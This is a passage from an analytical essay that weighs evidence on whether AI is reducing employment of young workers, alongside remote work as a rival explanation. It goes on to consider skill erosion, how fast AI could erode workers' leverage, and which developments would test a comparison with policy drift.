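The payroll study describes a pattern but does not prove its cause. To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records going back to 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The table shows how the difference for workers aged 22 to 25 changes when the researchers account for other features of the occupations.

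| What the comparison allows for | Employment change in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

With all three adjustments, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative decline of about 19 points to a relative rise of about 3, so the data are compatible with either a large AI effect or no effect.

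Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but it is unclear whether the adjustment is right. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so AI may reduce hiring specifically in jobs that require a degree. In that case, the adjustment would hide part of AI's effect. But if something else has reduced demand for young graduates, the adjustment correctly avoids attributing that decline to AI.

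Two findings make AI a more plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before 2022, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

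Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. In separate analyses, a score two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When both measures were in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

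Remote work could reduce junior hiring because inexperienced people are harder to supervise and train at a distance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Federal Reserve researchers thought remote work might explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. In jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing, the gap between younger and older workers widened only briefly in 2020, but in jobs that allow remote work it did not return to normal.

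The payroll study still found most of the gap when it used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. But the payroll study counted young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measured junior workers' share of new hires, which can fall because firms hire more senior people. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, before some of the widening that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. They say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

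Fairlie and Wu looked for effects on the class of 2026 and found little. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because unemployment always rises then as students finish college. The rate had not jumped, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase. Like Lambert and Schindler, they found some sign of a link with remote work.

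This result is compatible with a 19% employment gap. A graduate who trained as a programmer but takes a job in a shop counts as employed despite losing that career, so the unemployment rate is a poor measure of this kind of loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* raises a different doubt, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. Employ America, a policy research group, points out that recent graduates' position had been worsening for years before many firms used AI.

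The gap in the payroll data is probably real, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused. Anyone campaigning for a remedy would have to overcome this uncertainty. Employers can reasonably cite remote work as a cause, and even a legislator who blames AI will find it hard to write a law about job openings that were never created.

### Decisions and skills

When a government agency hands decisions to software, the people affected may not notice, because the letters look the same and they can still appeal. Errors can make the change visible. From 2016, an automated scheme in Australia known as Robodebt demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on faulty income calculations, which used simple averaging rather than AI. The government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. Even though many people had received demands for money they did not owe, the scheme took about three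 years to stop. A system that makes fewer mistakes would give people less reason to ask who is making the decisions.

A decline in skills can be even harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. This could happen before AI can do the work, and it would make reliance on AI harder to reverse. Lambert and Schindler make a related point about entry-level jobs, where most experienced workers learned their trade.

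Suppose an industry has 100 senior specialists. Four retire each year and are replaced by people hired as juniors five years earlier. If the industry cuts junior hiring by 19%, it will still have 100 seniors five years later. After that, only 3.24 people become senior each year while four retire, so about 92 seniors remain 15 years after the cut. The industry may never notice if AI can do the missing specialists' work. Otherwise, the shortage will appear long after the hiring decisions that caused it, and training replacements will take another five years.

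### How fast AI could erode leverage

The American minimum wage has lost about 2.6% of its value a year since 2009. AI capabilities are changing much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. The tests mostly cover software work, so they are weak evidence about nursing or plumbing.

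The employment gap for young workers is a better comparison with the minimum wage than the eightfold increase in what AI can do, which doesn't measure harm, though AI may have caused only part of the gap. The gap reached 19% in 43 months, or about 6% a year, more than twice as fast as the minimum wage eroded.

Faster losses are easier to notice, as the anger about inflation after 2021 showed, because people have less time to get used to them. But speed also leaves less time to organise. A simple model shows the trade-off:

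strength of resistance = share of workers organised × share of leverage left

Suppose workers lose their leverage evenly over 20 years, and each year another 5% of them organise. Resistance peaks after ten years, when half are organised and half their leverage is left, at 25% of what it would be if all of them were organised with full leverage. If they lose their leverage in five years instead, resistance peaks at only about 6%, after two and a half years, when 12.5% are organised. To reach 25%, workers would have to organise four times as fast.

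Alarm about AI might speed up organising that much, but the drift cases give little reason to count on it. Americans needed decades to win a partial reform of health insurance. The model's predictions are also too pessimistic for people who already have organisations, as Hollywood's writers did, and they leave out the effect of votes.

Firms adopt AI much more slowly than it improves. Employ America cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. More recent bureau results, cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026), show an increase from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share of firms using AI would double in about 28 months, seven times as long as the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. These figures include firms that use a chatbot only for emails.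 *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Slow adoption gives workers and legislators more time, but it may also make the change more abrupt when it comes. Firms that have tested AI for years without cutting staff could all lay people off in the next recession. Many workers would then lose their jobs within months, which would look more like an open cut than like drift.

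### What would show whether the comparison holds

We would expect no protest if people were losing nothing, so the absence of protest does not show that AI is eroding their influence unnoticed. Researchers have to establish that a loss occurred before they ask why nobody resisted it. The table lists developments that would help settle whether AI's effects resemble policy drift.

| Development to watch | Would favour the comparison | Would count against it |
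|---|---|---|
| Employment of young workers | The gap keeps widening through reduced hiring, and other causes cannot explain it | The gap closes while firms' use of AI continues to grow |
| Strikes over AI | Unions win less over time in the most automated industries | Unions keep winning good terms in those industries |
| Human-review laws | Reviewers handle more cases and overrule fewer, while the law stays the same | Legislatures tighten the rules as workloads grow |
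| Legislation | Bills with majority support fail repeatedly | Legislatures respond within a few years of a harm |
| Pace of job losses | Small losses each year, spread over many employers | Mass layoffs within a year or two |

Sudden mass layoffs would weaken the comparison with drift, but not the fear that people will lose influence. They would test Jedlička's expectation of conflict most directly. If large protests followed and governments changed course, his criticism of the gradual scenarios would look correct. If employers and governments could ignore such protests, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better explanation.

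Comparing countries could also help. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger workers' rights and social security. If firms in both places automated similar work but European workers kept more influence over pay, hiring and legislation, that would suggest that institutions can preserve workers' leverage even after employers need workers less. If workers lost influence at the same rate in both places, the technology would matter more than the institutions.
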